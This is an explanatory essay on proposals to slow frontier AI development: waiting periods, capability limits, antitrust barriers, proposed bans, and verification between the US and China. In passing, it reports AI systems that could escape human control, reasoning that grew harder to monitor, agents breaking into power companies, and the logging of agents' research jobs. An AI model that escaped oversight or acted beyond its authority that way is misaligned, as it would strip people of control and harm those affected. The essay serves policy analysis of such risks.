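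Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman soon qualified his support, saying "we do not mean 'stopping'" (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that the leading companies had kept releasing advanced models throughout the debate.

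On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from agreements between companies to legislation. Three of his five principles are about checking: risk assessments before training and internal use, compulsory testing by a body that can block a model, and embedded evaluators. The other two would affect speed directly. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes them as follows:

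- For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it in research aimed at improving later models.
- A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a set capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period ends on a fixed date, even if nobody has learned anything by then. The threshold could hold a company back for a week or for several years, depending on how hard the safety problem is. The threshold is therefore the stronger measure, but somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Disputes over a waiting period would mostly be about which models are "significantly" more capable and which research counts.

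### What Anthropic did itself

Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for security and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

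The company also postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. It says the delay will last at least six weeks and was not prompted by any incident. During the delay, it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws so far and has been moving over 100 more employees, including some of its most senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, so the company has not promised to keep them.

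Six weeks is a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. The company had told investors in October that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month, which is some evidence for the delay because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to confirm. Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as capability research, and the essay names nobody who checks which jobs used the new model. METR's team inside the company could presumably check this if Anthropic let it see the records.

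Anthropic's record on releases is more mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading, and Anthropic announced the pause in releases after that. Pausing releases also does little to slow research, because Anthropic's researchers use models before customers do.

### OpenAI's limit relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the industry limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argued that even an AI that shared human values perfectly could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series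 of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn, then

perplexity = 1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

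Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve and, unlike many tests, does not quickly reach a maximum score. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It is also a poor way to compare AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) showed that even fairly small models of the time beat people at this task, though they were far less intelligent in most other ways. A perplexity score could therefore show that one model is ahead of another, but not how far either is ahead of its users.

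OpenAI wants the first limit to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. This is sensible because Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. However, the essay does not say where the limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The two plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI's essay relies on standards that developers agree among themselves, while Amodei wants a law, because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". OpenAI supports federal legislation elsewhere, but its June blueprint would not let the government block a release. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future,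 but nobody could hold them to that without a verifier.

### What a waiting period would do

The effect of a waiting period depends mostly on how often new models arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company takes 120 days to build each new model and that each one makes its research 1.5 times as fast. With a wait of w days before each model may help to build the next, research speed rises over a year by a factor of

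1.5^(365 / (120 + w))

With no wait, each cycle takes 120 days, so the company completes about three a year (365 / 120 = 3.04) and its research becomes 3.4 times as fast. A 90-day wait lengthens each cycle to 210 days, so the company completes 1.74 a year and its research becomes 2.0 times as fast.

The wait matters more if AI shortens the time needed to build a model. The third column of the table assumes that the company can build a new model in 30 days. The last column shows the most cycles that could fit into a year if building a model took no time.

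| Wait | Yearly factor, 120-day cycle | Yearly factor, 30-day cycle | Most cycles in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 139 | No limit |
| 14 days | 3.0 | 29 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.3 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4 |

At today's pace, Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference. A 90-day wait would slow research noticeably, but it would be more valuable as insurance against a sudden acceleration. Even if the company could build models instantly, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four cycles a year. If each cycle made research 1.5 times as fast, research would become about five times as fast over the year. If building each model took 30 days, research would become about 3.4 times as fast, the same as for a company with a 120-day cycle and no wait.

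The calculation probably overstates the slowdown, because it assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which works at two-thirds of the new one's speed (1 / 1.5). In 90 days they would finish work that would take 60 days with the new model. The next model would then need only another 60 days, so the cycle would take 150 days rather than 210, and the yearly factor would be 2.7 rather than 2.0. A 14-day wait would lower the factor only from 3.4 to 3.3.

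Companies could also respond by making each model a bigger improvement. If each 210-day cycle made research 2.03 times as fast instead of 1.5 times, the yearly factor would return to 3.4. Or they could release many small updates, each just below the threshold for "significantly" more capable. The calculation also leaves out growth in computing power, discoveries made without AI, and the possibility that each improvement gets harder to find. It measures research speed rather than capability or danger.

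It also leaves out the main benefit, which is that people get 60 to 90 days to study a model before it helps design another. Some failures, like those of OpenAI's model for very long tasks, appear only in real use. Finding such a failure before the model has shaped its successor seems worth a delay, even if the delay barely changes the yearly factor.

### Why rivals may not be able to agree

If several companies agreed to wait together, none would lose its place, but they might be breaking competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". According to Lawfare, courts treat the plainest cases, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

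Antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause in AI development, as Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, when Anthropic raised the idea. An agreement between AI companies to develop AI more slowly resembles one between oil producers to pump less, because it limits what customers can buy. Showing that the agreement was meant to improve safety might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since it thought that question was for Congress.

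Lawyers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law allows restrictions that are a subordinate part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have limited their own options by talking about slowing down. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he says they could have emphasised joint safety procedures and treated slower releases only as a consequence.

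A European case shows how easily cooperation between companies can break competition law. Carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, which was legal, and then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. By the same reasoning, AI companies face much less legal risk if they agree on a minimum standard of safety than if they agree on a maximum level of capability, although pacing development would probably need both.

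The first lawsuit came within about a week of Amodei's September essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI, based largely on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their case looks weak because they must prove an agreement, and rivals who publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily made one. The plaintiffs would have better evidence if the companies then slowed down at the same time.

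Amodei had asked for a government waiver to let competitors discuss joint limits. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any company with a specific concern.

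Woodward cited a 2014 policy statement reassuring companies that they could share information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covers technical warnings but does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors in November whether to rely on existing law or create special protection. Companies can probably share details of a dangerous failure now, but they would be unwise to agree on a 90-day wait without official approval.

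A law imposing the same waiting period on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than agreeing with each other. If enforced, it would also solve the prisoner's dilemma. This is a strong practical argument for the legislation in Amodei's second essay.

### A ban instead

Some critics think pacing only delays a disaster. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, delaying each step toward it by 90 days does not make it safe. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

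Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, set out a detailed version of this position with three co-authors in *A Narrow Path* (2024). They want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, so that institutions and science have time to catch up. Because a ban that applied only once a system was superintelligent would come too late, they would also prohibit abilities that lead towards superintelligence, such as escaping from a controlled environment or improving other AI systems at machine speed.

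Banning these earlier steps makes a prohibition easier to enforce but much more disruptive. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research, so a strict ban on AI improving AI would affect the industry's ordinary work today as well as a hypothetical future system. Regulators would also have to decide how much automation to allow. Supporters of a ban can reply that the companies themselves describe this work as the most dangerous thing they do.

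Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In his commentary on the second essay, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states would not apply to a pause that included everyone. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support one.

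Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would find out. Amodei and supporters of a ban agree in principle that some AI should not be built until people can control it. The supporters want developers to demonstrate that control before they go any further, but Amodei would let them continue, more slowly, while they work out how to achieve it.

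### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not want him to design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares, and would benefit from every part of its plan. A leading company gains from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Karpf thinks the companies would abandon the proposals if they got in the way, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use existing law much more aggressively.

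He is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. He thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Evaluators invited in by a company could end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron, or could leave for better-paid jobs at the company they were checking.

Amodei's second essay answers part of Karpf's September objection by asking for an agency that can block models. But *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit, and that the draft Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October was much weaker. The test will be which version the company's lobbyists support when a committee starts writing the law. Self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, though, since a 90-day wait would slow Anthropic too, and a legislature can adopt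 the idea without letting the company write the definitions.

### Whether rivals would get ahead

The other common objection is that a slowdown gives the lead to whoever refuses to join. The invented numbers used above give a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. Suppose an American company is nine months, or about 2.3 cycles of 120 days, ahead of a Chinese one. The Chinese company doesn't wait between cycles and completes 3.04 a year. With a 90-day wait per cycle, the American company completes 1.74, so the Chinese company gains 1.3 cycles a year and catches up in about 21 months. With a 14-day wait, catching up would take about seven years.

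These figures are based on the assumption that both companies have the same computing power and benefit equally from each cycle. Amodei wants China to have less computing power, and he supports bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips. Export controls could offset some of the delay by slowing the rival too. But they also give China a reason to regard American talk of pacing as an attempt to stay ahead, which makes the third step of his plan harder.

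Racing does less to protect a lead if a rival steals the leader's model weights or trains on its models' outputs. Anthropic says it is using its delay partly to guard against theft, so some slowing may preserve more of the lead than it gives up. The objection that slowing lets rivals catch up is much stronger against a long pause by one country alone than against a wait of two or three months.

A country can slow AI development without waiting for an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a set level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. The group's earlier scenario put an international agreement before serious domestic rules, but the group now suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better. A US waiting period would give inspectors some practice before anyone tried to enforce one abroad.

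### Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline that followed Trump and Xi's September meeting. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

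The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese leaders both accepted that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a firm commitment of this kind would govern only how armies use AI, leaving companies free to develop it as fast as they liked.

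The hotline is modest but useful. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese power companies, officials in Beijing might reasonably mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick call could explain the break-in and help both sides shut the agents down. But callers can only share what they know, and OpenAI took days to notice the break-in in July.

Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. This is stricter than most American proposals, which cover the release of systems. The council could in theory impose such a rule on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it cannot replace an agreement between them. The UN's scientific panel and its new dialogue on AI can give other countries better information and a forum for their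 views, but neither can order a company to stop.

### How to check a promise to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei compared a global speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear missiles. He thought such a limit was barely possible. Anthropic had earlier pointed to treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. According to Scientific American, the company believed that the leading laboratories would all have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed.

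The missile treaties relied on things that people could count. Satellites could photograph launch silos, and under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces, inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in each country for years. The computation used to train AI is much harder to measure. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 FLOP a second, and uses 40% of that capacity for training. At 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Satellite images can show the building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips spent those days training a model or answering customers' questions.

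To verify a slowdown, inspectors would need to see what AI chips were being used for. Data centre records could show when a large training run began and ended, and sealed monitoring devices could make those records harder to fake. A limit on training would be the easiest to check, since the largest runs need many chips for a long time. But it would not account for better methods, which let a company get more capability from the same computation.

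A waiting period is harder to verify, because the forbidden act is an ordinary research job that uses a restricted model. OpenAI's Control Room already numbers its agents' research jobs. If such a system also recorded each job's model and purpose, an evaluator could look for forbidden jobs during the 90 days. Someone would still have to decide whether an experiment was for safety or capability, and some experiments serve both.

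A slowdown could be enforced within one country, where a regulator can demand a company's records and punish it for lying. Enforcement between rival countries is harder because inspections would expose secrets. A Chinese inspector who could read Anthropic's research logs, for example, would learn how to build a better model. The American and Chinese governments could begin with measures that require less access, such as declaring their largest data centres and notifying each other of major training runs. Either country might still hide a data centre, though a very large one is hard to build without anyone noticing the chips or the electricity use.

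### Agreement after a crisis

Governments that will not accept inspections today might accept them after a disaster. Researchers at Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argue that an AI crisis could lead to an agreement that now looks impossible, provided the necessary institutions are already in place.

After the Chernobyl accident, an existing institution helped countries reach an agreement quickly. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours at first. Five months later, countries adopted a convention that requires governments to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, already had experts, draft guidelines and a place to negotiate. No international body for AI has comparable technical staff or authority.

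Waiting for a crisis is dangerous, and having an institution in place does not guarantee that countries will cooperate. The World Health Organization was 71 years old when COVID-19 appeared, and the United States and China still spent much of the pandemic blaming each other. A serious AI incident could lead to similar blame, particularly if each government suspected the other of causing it. Before one occurs, the two governments could use their new dialogue to agree on what counts as an incident, which technical experts should talk to each other, and what evidence each side would share. None of this requires either country to slow down, so it is probably the easiest part of Amodei's third step to begin now.
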